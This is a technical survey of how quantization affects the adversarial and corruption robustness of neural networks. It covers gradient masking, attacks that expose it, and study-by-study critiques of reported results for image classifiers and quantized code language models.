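Galloway and colleagues suspected gradient masking in their own binarized networks. They found that the logits of a smaller binarized network were about 4 times as large as those of the scaled and full-precision versions, and concluded that these large logits saturated the softmax. They also described a second kind of masking, in which the gradients are discontinuous, that is harder to overcome. They reported that binarization still helped against the Carlini-Wagner attack. Binarized networks kept about 19% accuracy after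 1,000 iterations, while the full-precision ones had fallen to zero much earlier.

Their best result against that attack came from redrawing the binary weights of one layer at random for each prediction, so the attack took the gradient of a different random network at every step. Accuracy was 71% after 100 iterations and 38% after 1,000. An attacker can instead average the gradient over many draws, but they did not test that.

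### The diagnosis of obfuscated gradients

A few months later, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defenses from ICLR 2018 in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, their term for gradient masking that results from a defense's design. Their attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partially.

"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" distinguishes shattered gradients, which come from non-differentiable operations or numerical instability; stochastic gradients, which come from randomness at test time; and gradients that vanish or explode in very deep computations. Rounding shatters gradients, and redrawing weights makes them stochastic. Gradients also vanish when large logits saturate the softmax, which can happen even in a shallow network.

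One of the nine defenses, thermometer encoding, is a form of input quantization. It replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 on a ten-level scale becomes six ones followed by four zeros. Its inventors reported 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the usual budget, and 80% after adding adversarial training, under an attack they had built for the discrete encoding. Athalye and colleagues kept the true encoding in the forward pass and used a smooth approximation in the backward pass. Accuracy fell to 0% without adversarial training and 30% with it. Adversarial training without the encoding kept accuracy at 47%, so the encoding had made the network less robust, probably because the network had trained against a weak attack.

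This is the general form of BPDA, the attack that Sridhar and colleagues used on rounded features. The straight-through estimator is the special case where the approximation is the identity, and Athalye and colleagues used it to defeat a defense that reduces the bit depth of the input image. They argue that each gradient is slightly wrong but the errors average out over many iterations. They also found that the forward pass has to use the real operation, because using the approximation there too made the attack many times less effective on one defense and useless on another. The plots by Khalil and colleagues compare a binarized network with a stand-in that is smooth in both the forward and backward passes, so they may overstate how hard the binarized network is to attack with BPDA.

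Khalil and colleagues attacked binarized networks without using gradients. These networks are piecewise constant, so they could write the search for the best perturbation as an integer program, which standard solvers can solve exactly. This worked only for small networks and small perturbation budgets, but it showed that a gradient attack fell short of the best achievable perturbation. Their faster method, IProp, works backward from the last hidden layer. It picks the activations there that would most favor the target class, looks for activations one layer earlier that would produce as many of them as possible, and repeats this until it reaches the pixels.

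### Temperature-scaled attacks

Gupta and Ajanthan (2020), in *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks*, showed that a much simpler change is enough. They binarized every layer of several CIFAR-10 classifiers, in some cases only the weights and in others the activations too, and ran 20 steps of PGD at a budget of 8 brightness levels. They then repeated the attack with temperature scaling, which multiplies all the logits by a constant β before the softmax. Accuracies are in percent:

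| Network | Binarized | Clean | PGD | PGD, 20 random restarts | Scaled PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Nothing | 94.46 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| ResNet-18 | Weights | 93.18 | 26.98 | 17.91 | 0.00 |
| ResNet-18 | Weights and activations | 87.67 | 8.57 | 1.94 | 0.04 |
| VGG-16 | Nothing | 93.31 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| VGG-16 | Weights | 91.53 | 47.32 | 38.49 | 0.00 |
| VGG-16 | Weights and activations | 89.69 | 78.01 | 59.26 | 0.02 |

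In the last row, accuracy falls from 78% under a standard attack to 0.02% when the attacker rescales the logits. Changing the step size of plain PGD did not reduce the binarized networks' accuracy to zero. The amount of gradient masking varies a lot between architectures. A ResNet-50 and a DenseNet-121 with binarized weights and activations had less than 1% accuracy under plain PGD, so rescaling could lower it by less than one percentage point.

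To choose β, Gupta and Ajanthan split the input gradient into two factors. One is the error signal at the logits, which is each class's predicted probability, minus 1 for the correct class. The other is the Jacobian, the matrix of slopes of the logits with respect to the pixels. A large β drives the error signal to zero, and a β near zero shrinks the gradient through the Jacobian. Their first method sets β to 1 divided by the Jacobian's average singular value. That average was 35.3 for the ResNet-18 with binarized weights, so a logit gap of 110 would shrink to about 3.1. If the correct class still has a probability above 0.99, the method lowers β further.

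The second method picks β separately for each image to maximize the size of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixels. In a two-class ReLU network, this size is proportional to β² · p(1 − p), with p computed after scaling. For a logit gap of 110, it peaks when the logits are divided by about 46, which reduces the gap to about 2.4. Both methods are fast. Generating one FGSM example took 0.015 seconds without scaling, 0.016 with the first method and 0.093 with the second.

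Gupta and Ajanthan say scaling works by making zero entries of the gradient nonzero. Their measurements support this for the ResNet-18 with binarized weights. Its gradient's sign vector had an average length of 43.9, against about 55 for a vector with no zeros. If the zeros fell on whole images, about one image in five had no gradient. But in the version with binarized activations, the length was already about 55 before scaling, so zeros cannot explain why scaling helped there. Scaling also changes how much each class contributes to the gradient, and it restores the term for the correct class that FP32 rounds away. That seems a more likely reason, though they did not test it.

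PGD also reduced the accuracy of the ResNet-18 with binarized weights to 0% when it used the AutoAttack loss that ignores the scale of the logits. When the activations were binarized too, accuracy under this attack was 4.57%, compared with 0.04% or less with temperature scaling. An evaluation with AutoAttack would therefore have exposed most of this masking.

On adversarially trained networks, scaling the logits strengthens the attack only slightly. Three ResNet-18 networks with binarized weights scored 41% to 43% under plain PGD and 39% to 42% under the better scaled version, so most of their accuracy under attack did not depend on saturation. A full-precision network with the same training fell from 48.73% to 47.17%. A poorly chosen scale can even weaken the attack. With β fixed at 0.1, the full-precision network scored 61.27%, perhaps because its logits were already small and shrinking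 them spread the attack evenly over all the wrong classes instead of concentrating it on the nearest one.

All of these tests used 1-bit networks. Gupta and Ajanthan believe that the result extends to networks with more bits, but they did not test this. They also found no masking in ImageNet networks that keep the first and last layers at full precision and multiply each layer by a scaling factor, which agrees with Galloway and colleagues' results for scaled networks. Bernhard, Moellic and Dutertre (2019), in *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks*, likewise saw no masking when they quantized only the weights and left the first and last layers unquantized. Saturation therefore seems to be a problem of unscaled binarized networks, and there is little reason to expect it in a typical 4-bit or 8-bit network.

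Rescaling the logits has since become a general test, and *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) includes it in an evaluation of full-precision defenses. *Quantization Aware Attack*, a newer attack cited in *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses* (2025), addresses a different problem by quantizing a model to make its adversarial examples transfer better. For language models on small devices, *Securing LLMs in the Wild* warns that masking gives a false sense of security and that attackers easily get around it with black-box attacks, transfer attacks or expectation over transformation. The last method averages the gradient over a model's random choices, so it suits randomly redrawn weights, but deterministic rounding has no random choices to average over unless the attacker adds noise.

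### Checks for masking and what they miss

Athalye and colleagues list five signs of gradient masking and warn that the list may not cover every case. Results on quantized networks show how checks for these signs can fail.

Extra steps almost always strengthen an attack, so it is suspicious when they make no difference. Bernhard and colleagues found that a fully binarized CIFAR-10 network kept 66% accuracy under both FGSM and BIM, the iterated version of FGSM. This result is ambiguous, however, because an attack also stops improving once it has found every adversarial example it can. Partially masked gradients can also go undetected by this check. The accuracy of the ResNet-18 with binarized weights fell from 40.49% under FGSM to 26.98% under PGD, as it would without masking, but a better attack reduced it to zero.

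A larger budget should lower accuracy, and with no limit accuracy should reach zero, because the attacker could replace the image with one from another class. In *Modeling Adversarial Noise for Adversarial Training* (2021), the accuracy of an adversarially trained network fell from 44.83% at a budget of 8 brightness levels to 26.59% at 16, 14.66% at 32 and 8.12% at 64. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) found that a published full-precision defense, Adversarial Interpolation, kept some accuracy under unlimited PGD. But raising the budget did not reveal the masking in the binarized ResNet-18, which Gupta and Ajanthan attribute to PGD's random starting point. A larger budget allows a larger random start, and this noise alone can lower accuracy even when the gradient contributes nothing.

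Black-box attacks should not beat white-box ones, because a white-box attacker can run them too. This comparison revealed gradient masking in Galloway's binarized networks and in thermometer encoding. Thermometer encoding kept 80% accuracy under its inventors' white-box attack but 67% on transferred examples. Lin and colleagues found the same pattern in an adversarially trained network with 2-bit tanh activations, which had 71.03% accuracy under white-box PGD but 61.57% on transferred examples. They attributed the masking to tanh, since a 2-bit network with ReLU6 activations showed no sign of it.

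The result depends on the black-box attack, as tests by Bernhard and colleagues show. They compared BIM with two attacks that only query the network. ZOO estimates the slope by changing one pixel at a time by a tiny amount, and SPSA changes all the pixels at once. The table gives accuracy in percent for networks with quantized weights and activations:

| Network | BIM (white-box) | ZOO | SPSA |
|---|---|---|---|
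| CIFAR-10, full precision | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, 2 bits | 6 | 83 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, 1 bit | 66 | 56 | 16 |
| SVHN, 1 bit | 79 | 82 | 40 |

On the 1-bit SVHN network, the black-box attack ZOO does slightly worse than the white-box attack, so someone who used only ZOO for this check would miss the problem that SPSA reveals. Rounding makes ZOO unreliable because a tiny change to one pixel usually leaves every rounded activation unchanged, giving a slope of zero, but occasionally pushes one over a threshold, giving a very large slope. The Carlini-Wagner attack reduced the 1-bit CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 11%, but its largest pixel changes averaged 0.08, against 0.03 for BIM and SPSA, so SPSA is the fairer comparison.

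The remaining check samples at least 100,000 random points per image within the perturbation budget and tests whether the network misclassifies any of them when the gradient attack has failed. Random perturbations are much weaker than chosen ones, so this check can detect only a severe failure of the gradient attack.

Each check can miss masking, so Athalye and colleagues suggest running many attacks and keeping the most successful one for each image. An image counts as correct only if the network withstands every attack. For a quantized network, these results suggest that the attacks should include PGD with straight-through gradients and rescaled logits, examples transferred from the full-precision version, and SPSA.

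## Adversarial robustness measured at a fixed precision

At the usual CIFAR-10 perturbation budget of 8 brightness levels, an ordinary network has almost no robust accuracy at any precision, so rounding can't reduce it much. Large reported gains from quantization alone mostly come from smaller budgets, or from attacks that the rounding itself blocks. An adversarially trained network does have robust accuracy that quantization could reduce, but whether this happens depends less on the number of bits than on how the engineer rounds the network and trains it afterward.

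Li, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization on Adversarial Robustness*, tried to explain why earlier studies disagree. They prepared one small image classifier, ResNet20, in eleven ways on CIFAR-10, each at several precisions, and attacked the resulting networks with PGD.

### Ordinary training, small and large budgets

Without adversarial training, lower precision made networks more robust to attacks that could change each pixel by at most 1 brightness level. Cutting the activations from 32 bits to 2, with the weights at full precision, raised accuracy under PGD-20 by 33.47 percentage points. Cutting only the weights to 2 bits raised it by 7.31 points. Rounding activations, unlike rounding weights, removes perturbations too small to push an activation across a rounding threshold, and a change of one brightness level is often that small.

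Some of the 33 points may come from gradient masking, since rounded activations also make gradients less reliable. Li and colleagues ran AutoAttack to guard against this. They describe it as a black-box attack, but three of its four component attacks use gradients.

The gain disappears at a perturbation budget of 8, where a network with 2-bit weights and activations classified only one of the 10,000 test images correctly (0.01% accuracy).

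Li and colleagues attribute the conflict in the literature to differences of this kind. That seems right, but their summary of earlier findings is unreliable. They report that robustness fell with fewer bits in Sen and colleagues' work and rose in Fu and colleagues' work, the reverse of the fixed-precision results described earlier. They also report that it rose in Lin and colleagues' work, though those networks became more robust only with the training penalty.

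### Where adversarial training enters the pipeline

For post-training quantization, Li and colleagues used PWLQ, which uses finer steps in the ranges where most values lie. For quantization-aware training they used PACT, which learns where to clip the activations. They started from either random weights or those of a full-precision network trained normally or adversarially. In the table, "distillation" means training the quantized network, without adversarial examples, to imitate an adversarially trained full-precision one. The PGD columns give accuracy under attack at a budget of 8, and all figures are in percent.

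| Starting weights and method | PGD, 4 bits | PGD, 6 bits | PGD, 8 bits | PGD, 32 bits | Clean, 4 bits | Clean, 32 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, post-training | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 87.91 | 92.15 |
| Robust, post-training | 47.84 | 47.74 | 46.58 | 46.43 | 76.16 | 77.06 |
| Robust, ordinary quantization-aware training | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 88.95 | 90.93 |
| Random, adversarial quantization-aware training | 45.83 | 46.48 | 46.79 | 46.83 | 72.17 | 76.30 |
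| Ordinary, adversarial quantization-aware training | 50.29 | 37.14 | 36.89 | 41.25 | 64.95 | 70.65 |
| Robust, adversarial quantization-aware training | 48.48 | 47.57 | 47.36 | 46.34 | 76.18 | 77.46 |
| Robust, distillation | 45.10 | 48.50 | 48.16 | 47.87 | 74.40 | 76.71 |
| Random, distillation | 34.58 | 35.66 | 34.75 | 40.66 | 74.21 | 72.18 |
| Ordinary, distillation | 19.40 | 18.71 | 18.52 | 31.64 | 69.98 | 71.55 |

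A robust network loses its robustness when it is fine-tuned with ordinary quantization-aware training to recover accuracy lost to rounding. At 4 bits, clean accuracy rose to 88.95%, but accuracy under PGD ended at 0.10%. The same fine-tuning at 32 bits left accuracy under PGD at 0.00%, so rounding is not the cause.

Precision has little effect on adversarial robustness if quantization preserves the robust weights. When Li and colleagues rounded a robust network after training, its robustness rose slightly, from 46.43% at 32 bits to 47.84% at 4, although they write that fewer bits lower it. With adversarial quantization-aware training from a robust start, the 4-bit network scored highest, but they call a moderate precision best. Fewer bits lowered robustness by 1.0 point with adversarial training from random weights, and by 2.8 points with distillation from robust ones. Each score has a sampling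 error of about half a point with 10,000 test images, and they give only one score per setting, so most of these differences are hard to tell from chance variation. The loss was similarly small, at 1.6 points, for the 2-bit ResNet-18 that Lin and colleagues trained against PGD.

Two of the larger differences need another explanation. When Li and colleagues trained adversarially from ordinary weights, the 4-bit network had the lowest clean accuracy in the table and the highest accuracy under PGD, 13 points above the 6-bit network. The gain could be real, but gradient masking would look the same, and PGD alone can't distinguish the two. Distillation from ordinary weights lost 13 points at 8 bits and no more down to 4 bits. If coarse steps were the cause, 4 bits should be much worse than 8, so the cause is probably some other part of the quantized training, perhaps the learned clipping.

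Starting from a robust network also saves compute. Generating adversarial examples with 7-step PGD adds about seven times the compute of ordinary training, and post-training quantization avoids this if a robust original already exists. Distillation from robust weights still reached 47.93% at 6 bits with 1% of the training data, but only 43.42% at 4 bits.

The comparison provides little evidence about very low precision, where rounding should enlarge perturbations the most. At 2 bits, training failed to converge in every adversarial pipeline, and post-training quantization also failed.

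### When rounding breaks a robust network

In *A Layer-wise Adversarial-aware Quantization Optimization for Improving Robustness* (2021), Chang Song, Riya Ranjan and Hai Li report that adversarially trained networks lose more from quantization than ordinary ones. After training, they rounded only the weights of a four-layer network for MNIST and a 32-layer wide ResNet for CIFAR-10. On MNIST, the adversarially trained network fell further behind the ordinary one as the number of bits decreased. On CIFAR-10, both networks collapsed at 1 and 2 bits.

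The table gives their percent accuracies under white-box PGD for the adversarially trained networks. A logarithmic grid has the same number of levels as an even one, but its levels are closer together near zero.

| Weights | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, PGD | MNIST, clean | MNIST, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 87.3 | 46.8 | 98.4 | 94.4 |
| 3 bits, even grid | 19.8 | 17.7 | 42.7 | 40.2 |
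| 3 bits, logarithmic grid | 33.9 | 28.5 | 93.5 | 81.6 |
| Layer-wise choice | 81.8 | 48.6 | 94.3 | 82.4 |

On the even grid, the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy fell by 29 points under PGD and by 67 points on clean images. The network no longer worked as a classifier even without an attack, and PGD lowered its accuracy by only another 2 points. Reported alone, the PGD result would make this general loss of accuracy look like a loss of robustness.

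The number of bits is only part of the cause, because the spacing of the levels also affects accuracy. Spacing the eight levels differently raised the MNIST network's clean accuracy from 42.7% to 93.5%. Li and colleagues' 4-bit networks, which rounded activations as well as weights, lost less than one percentage point of clean accuracy with a quantizer that also adapts its spacing.

Song, Ranjan and Li propose choosing the precision layer by layer. Their algorithm starts each layer at 1 bit and adds bits until the Lipschitz constant of the rounded weights is at most 110% of the original and the constant of the rounding error is below 0.3 (or 1.5, in layers whose own constant is 3 or more). It does this for both grids and keeps the better one.

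For CIFAR-10, the algorithm chose the logarithmic grid in every layer, with 2 bits in nine layers, 3 bits in twenty, and 4 bits in the first two layers and the last. The average is 2.8 bits per layer, fewer than in the uniform 3-bit network that scored 33.9%. Since removing bits from nine layers is unlikely to have helped, the extra bit in the first two layers and the last must account for nearly all of the recovery to 81.8%.

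They conclude that their method restores robustness to the full-precision level. It does so on CIFAR-10 under iterative attacks, but on MNIST, accuracy under PGD stays 12 points below full precision, while clean accuracy is only 4 points lower. The MNIST result is a better example of lost robustness than the collapsed CIFAR-10 network, although MNIST is an easy task.

### 8-bit networks on microcontrollers

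Most quantized networks in small devices use 8 bits, which is precise enough that rounding should hardly change an adversarial perturbation of the usual size. Costa and Pinto (2024) nevertheless concluded in *David and Goliath* that 8-bit networks are generally more robust than 16-bit and full-precision ones.

Costa and Pinto tested three image classifiers of the kind that run on microcontrollers, chips with a single core and very little memory. One recognizes CIFAR-10 objects, one detects whether a person is in the picture, and one identifies coffee plant diseases. All three had ordinary training followed by post-training quantization of weights and activations. Costa and Pinto tuned each attack on the full-precision network, aiming to push its accuracy below chance, then used the same settings on the quantized versions.

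The direct attacks only query the network. ZOO and the two versions of Square Attack (one limits the perturbation's L2 norm, the other its L∞ norm) use the class probabilities, while the Boundary Attack and GeoDA use only the predicted label. The last column of the table gives accuracy on examples made for the full-precision network. All figures are CIFAR-10 accuracies in percent, and clean accuracy was 87.5% to 88.3%.

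| Attack | Full precision | 16 bits | 8 bits | 8 bits, transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO | 24.7 | 72.0 | 87.5 | 39.6 |
| Square, L2 | 47.3 | 46.6 | 67.8 | 56.3 |
| Square, L∞ | 6.1 | 16.4 | 82.3 | 29.9 |
| Boundary | 7.7 | 8.0 | 6.5 | 69.7 |
| GeoDA | 11.0 | 22.0 | 13.0 | 66.2 |

The 8-bit network looks much more robust than the full-precision network to attacks that use output probabilities, but not to attacks that use only labels. Under ZOO it kept its full clean accuracy because the attack ended without changing any pixels. For all three probability-based attacks, adversarial examples made on the full-precision network lowered the 8-bit network's accuracy more than the direct attack did, which is a standard sign of gradient masking, as Costa and Pinto say. When they estimated the gradients by making small changes to the input, 88% of the entries were zero at 8 bits, compared with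 70% at full precision.

Output rounding may also contribute. With 8 bits for the probabilities, 0.999 and 0.997 can both become 255/256, so an attacker can make small progress without seeing any change in the output. Boundary and GeoDA use only the predicted labels, which would explain why they still worked. Costa and Pinto did not test this explanation.

Running an L∞ version of the Carlini-Wagner attack on the full-precision network produced the most damaging adversarial examples. They reduced accuracy to 0.0% at full precision, 0.3% at 16 bits and 5.6% at 8 bits. The 76-point advantage under Square Attack therefore shrank to at most 5.6 points.

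Costa and Pinto also infer from the Boundary Attack that images lie further from the decision boundary at low precision. The attack starts from a heavily altered image and shrinks the change for as long as the image stays misclassified. On CIFAR-10 it ended with an average L2 change of 0.19 at full precision and 1.38 at 8 bits. But the final change is only an upper bound on the distance to the boundary, and Carlini-Wagner examples with an average L2 change of 0.26 fooled the 8-bit network on almost every image. The figure of 1.38 therefore mostly reflects the poor performance of the Boundary Attack, whose steps probably became too small to survive the rounding of the input.

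*On Adversarial Robustness of Quantized Neural Networks Against Direct Attacks* (2024), a study from the Fraunhofer institute FOKUS, has the same weakness. It tests networks of 1 to 16 bits, trained from scratch on MNIST and CIFAR-10 without adversarial examples, against five attacks that include FGSM, Carlini-Wagner and the Boundary Attack. The paper reports that even the successful attacks needed larger distortions on quantized networks, and it describes this as some degree of robustness. The result is evidence that those attacks work less efficiently on quantized networks, which matters if a defender can detect large distortions, but smaller adversarial perturbations may still exist.

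Costa and Pinto did not run a white-box attack on the quantized networks. They argue that the step size varies too much within each layer for the usual straight-through gradients to work, so an attacker would have to convert the network back to floating point, attack that version, and transfer the adversarial examples. This seems too pessimistic about white-box attacks, because an attacker who knows the weights and step sizes can use backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), whatever the step sizes are.

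They also rounded adversarially trained networks to 8 bits, and clean accuracy barely changed (from 82.17% to 81.76% for CIFAR-10 with PGD training). Whenever a training defense met their standard of losing less than 20 points of accuracy under attack at full precision, it also did so at 8 bits. This agrees with Li and colleagues' results for post-training quantization.

### The reply in *Breaking TinyML*

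Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking TinyML*, attacked the same kind of 8-bit network without needing its weights or probabilities. They sent 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images to the device, recorded the predicted labels, and trained a full-precision network to reproduce them. This substitute agreed with the target on about 83% of images. They ran FGSM and PGD on the substitute, with a budget of 8, and tried 1,000 of the resulting images on the target.

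| Target | Clean | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8 bits | 85.3% | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| CIFAR-10, full precision | 84.8% | 51.1% | 40.2% |
| Person detection, 8 bits | 86.1% | 73.4% | 75.7% |
| Person detection, full precision | 86.5% | 75.5% | 74.4% |

Huckelberry and colleagues' attack is almost equally effective against full-precision and 8-bit networks, although they call its effectiveness hardware-specific and say that it exploits weaknesses unique to quantized networks. With 1,000 images, the 2.2-point gap between the two precisions under PGD is about one standard error, and for person detection the sign of the gap depends on the attack. They base their claim on a comparison with other methods. Square Attack does far better than theirs on the full-precision network and far worse on the 8-bit one, so their attack ranks higher against quantized networks even though its own strength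 barely changes.

That comparison is also uneven. Huckelberry and colleagues allowed their attack to change pixels by 0.03, but they copied the results for the other attacks from Costa and Pinto, whose L∞ Square Attack changed pixels by only about 0.01. The Huckelberry attack is faster, though. Collecting the labels took between half an hour and 3.4 hours, depending on the chip, and Huckelberry's group estimates that the L∞ Square Attack would take 9 to 68 hours.

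The near-equal scores of the 8-bit and full-precision networks under this attack are a useful correction to *David and Goliath*. The attack doesn't use the rounded network's probabilities or gradients, so rounding should not make it fail. Both scores come from an attacker who knows little, and the Carlini-Wagner result above suggests that the true values are much lower.

### Vision transformers

Most of this evidence comes from small convolutional networks. Vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and process them as a sequence, may respond differently to rounding. *Understanding vision transformer robustness through the lens of out-of-distribution detection* (2026) reports that four small transformers performed fairly well after post-training quantization to 8 and 6 bits, but at 4 bits their accuracy on ordinary images dropped by 11.9% to more than 17%. The two models pretrained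 on the larger ImageNet-22k dataset lost the most. The study didn't test adversarial attacks, but these losses limit robust accuracy at 4 bits, since an image that a network misclassifies without an attack can't count toward its robust accuracy.

Quantization has mixed results against patch attacks, which can change the pixels in a small region of the image by any amount. In *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses*, patches still succeeded more than 70% of the time against 2-bit convolutional networks. Against Swin-S, a transformer, one patch attack's success rate dropped from 91.80% at 32 bits to 62.11% at 8 bits. A drop of about 30 points is surprisingly large for a grid as fine as 8 bits. If the patches came from the 32-bit network, as in the paper's tests across architectures, some of the drop would reflect poor transfer, and an attacker who optimized the patch on the 8-bit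 network could do better.

### Language models that write code

*Smaller = Weaker?* (Fang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve language models with their 8-bit and 4-bit versions on Python programming problems. The models came from the LLaMA, DeepSeek, CodeGen and StarCoder families and had between 350 million and 33 billion parameters. A problem counted as solved if the generated program passed all its tests.

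They altered the wording of each problem in three ways. The first edit capitalized up to five random letters, the second replaced each word with a synonym with a probability of 15%, and the third translated the problem into German and back. For each model and edit, they divided the original model's drop in accuracy by the quantized model's drop, so a ratio above 1 means the quantized model lost less accuracy.

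The quantized model was more robust in 65 of 126 cases (51.59%) and the original in 54 (42.86%), with the rest tied. If quantization made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur more than a third of the time. The cases also overlap, because two of the four benchmarks contain the same problems as the other two, with more tests. The paper's conclusion gives the quantized model's share as 59.72%, which conflicts with its abstract and results.

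The ratio can also exaggerate small differences. One benchmark, HumanEval, has 164 problems, so a ratio of 5 could mean that the original model failed five more problems and the quantized model one more. Fang and colleagues see that models of 1 to 3 billion parameters tend to gain robustness from quantization and those above 7 billion tend to lose it, with many exceptions. On HumanEval and its extended version, the original LLaMA models were more robust than the quantized ones in 15 of 18 cases.

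These edits are much weaker than the pixel attacks in the rest of this section. Fang and colleagues drew each edit at random or from a translation program and did not search for the most harmful wording, though they call the edits adversarial attacks. The closest equivalent for images is random noise or a slight change of lighting. An attack comparable to PGD would use gradients or many queries to choose the words.

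Text also has no direct equivalent of ε. Replacing "given" with "specified" swaps one input vector for another that can be many rounding steps away, so the argument that rounding erases small perturbations may not apply. The study is reasonable evidence that 8-bit and 4-bit code models tolerate rephrased instructions about as well as the unquantized models do, but it provides little evidence about how they would respond to a determined attacker.

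Fang and colleagues also added random noise to the weights, at five levels from 0.0001 to 0.01. From 0.003 upward, most quantized models solved more problems than their originals, though the quantized CodeGen-2B solved fewer. They say they added noise only to "gradient-related parameters". This may have excluded the quantized weights, because the software they used, bitsandbytes, stores those weights as integers, and PyTorch does not compute gradients for integers. If so, the quantized models received much less noise than the originals, which could explain their better results and would make the comparison unfair.

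### Results by study

The table gives the change in accuracy under attack, in percentage points, relative to full precision. "Weak" marks results from a one-step attack, a small budget, random edits, or an attacker who doesn't use the quantized network's own gradients.

| Study | Model | Precision | Attack | Effect of fewer bits | Strength of attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sen and colleagues | MNIST, ordinary training | Several low precisions | FGSM | Higher accuracy | Weak: one step |
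| Lin and colleagues | Wide ResNet, ordinary training | 1 to 5 bits | FGSM | 9 to 31 points lower | Weak: one step |
| Lin and colleagues | ResNet-18, adversarial training | 2-bit activations | PGD | 1.6 lower | Stronger |
| Fu and colleagues | Adversarially trained classifier | Low precision | PGD-20 | Lower accuracy | Stronger |
| Li and colleagues | ResNet20, ordinary training | 2-bit activations | PGD-20, ε = 1 | 33.5 higher | Weak: small budget |
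| Li and colleagues | ResNet20, ordinary training | 2 to 8 bits | PGD, ε = 8 | None, all near zero | Stronger |
| Li and colleagues | ResNet20, robust, then rounded | 4 bits | PGD, ε = 8 | 1.4 higher | Stronger |
| Li and colleagues | ResNet20, adversarial training while quantized, from random weights | 4 bits | PGD, ε = 8 | 1.0 lower | Stronger |
| Song, Ranjan and Li | Wide ResNet, robust, then rounded | 3-bit weights, even grid | PGD | 29.1 lower, with clean accuracy 67.5 lower | Stronger |
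| Song, Ranjan and Li | Wide ResNet, robust, then rounded | 2- to 4-bit weights, by layer | PGD | 1.8 higher | Stronger |
| Costa and Pinto | CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 8 bits | Square, L∞ | 76.2 higher | Weak: queries only |
| Costa and Pinto | CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 8 bits | Carlini-Wagner, L∞, transferred | 5.6 higher | Weak: transferred |
| *On Adversarial Robustness of Quantized Neural Networks Against Direct Attacks* | MNIST and CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 1 to 16 bits | Five direct attacks | Attacks need larger distortions | Mixed |
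| Huckelberry and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 8 bits | PGD on a substitute, ε = 8 | 2.2 lower | Weak: transferred |
| *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses* | Swin-S transformer | 8 bits | Patch | Attack succeeds 30 points less often | Unclear: patches may be transferred |
| Fang and colleagues | Twelve code models | 4 and 8 bits | Reworded prompts | Better in 65 cases, worse in 54 | Weak: random edits |

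## Random noise in inputs, computations and stored weights

Coarse rounding can raise a network's accuracy under attack while lowering it on blurred or noisy photographs. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) reported this in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Quantized Models*, a short paper mainly about one ImageNet classifier, ResNet18. The longer version, *RobustMQ* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2023), gives full results for ResNet18, ResNet50, RegNetX600M and MobileNetV2. Xiao and colleagues trained each network from a full-precision original at 2, 4, 6 and 8 bits, using three methods of quantization-aware training. The methods were PACT, DoReFa, which clips activations to the range 0 to 1, and LSQ, which learns the step size. Twelve of the 48 quantized networks failed to train, including every 2-bit version of RegNetX600M and MobileNetV2.

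### Corrupted images

Xiao and colleagues used 15 corruptions from ImageNet-C, a standard benchmark, each at five levels of severity. The corruptions include random pixel noise, blur, weather effects such as fog, and digital effects such as JPEG compression. The table gives accuracies in percent for ResNet18 with LSQ. The last row counts an image as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under all of FGSM, AutoAttack and three versions of PGD.

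| Test | Full precision | 2 bits | 4 bits | 6 bits | 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 71.06 | 65.97 | 70.52 | 71.10 | 71.31 |
| Average of 15 corruptions | 32.78 | 26.42 | 30.95 | 31.67 | 31.70 |
| Gaussian noise | 25.88 | 19.85 | 25.79 | 26.31 | 26.21 |
| Impulse noise | 19.76 | 12.70 | 17.54 | 18.37 | 18.34 |
| Defocus blur | 28.34 | 20.79 | 25.01 | 25.78 | 25.91 |
| Changed contrast | 34.32 | 25.92 | 30.65 | 31.49 | 31.72 |
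| L∞ PGD, ε = 0.5 brightness levels | 13.96 | 33.01 | 21.27 | 17.54 | 16.21 |
| All attacks combined | 1.30 | 3.73 | 1.78 | 1.49 | 1.36 |

At 4 to 8 bits, the quantized networks lose 1 to 2 percentage points of accuracy on corrupted images and almost nothing on clean ones. The 2-bit DoReFa network loses 8.8 points on clean images and 9.5 on corrupted ones, which is 12% and 29% of the respective full-precision scores. Xiao and colleagues write that 2-bit networks lose far more under corruption than on clean images, which is true only of the loss relative to the original accuracy.

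Gaussian noise does almost no extra damage at 4 bits or more, and most of the loss comes from blur and contrast changes. This fits the earlier calculation, in which rounding significantly enlarges only perturbations that are small compared with the rounding step. A second test supports this explanation. Xiao and colleagues showed the networks sequences of more than 30 frames in which a corruption changes gradually, and measured how often the predicted class changed between consecutive frames. For the DoReFa ResNet18, whose clean accuracy at 4 bits is within half a point of full precision, going from full precision to 4 bits raised this rate only from 16.4% to 18.5% under Gaussian noise, but from 3.9% to 10.5% under slow changes in brightness. Averaged over ten kinds of sequence, the rate was 9.8% at full precision, 15.2% at 4 bits and 28.3% at 2 bits. A device that processes video could therefore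 give predictions that flip between frames even if its accuracy on single images looks normal.

The ranking reverses under attack, and networks with fewer bits generally score higher. But the perturbation budget is half a brightness level, a sixteenth of the usual CIFAR-10 budget, and every network falls to almost zero at larger budgets. Much of the advantage also depends on the attack. The 2-bit network in the table leads by 19 points under PGD but by only 2.4 under all attacks combined, and Xiao and colleagues note that LSQ networks are vulnerable to AutoAttack. They call the combined score a lower bound on robustness, but it is an upper bound, like every robust accuracy.

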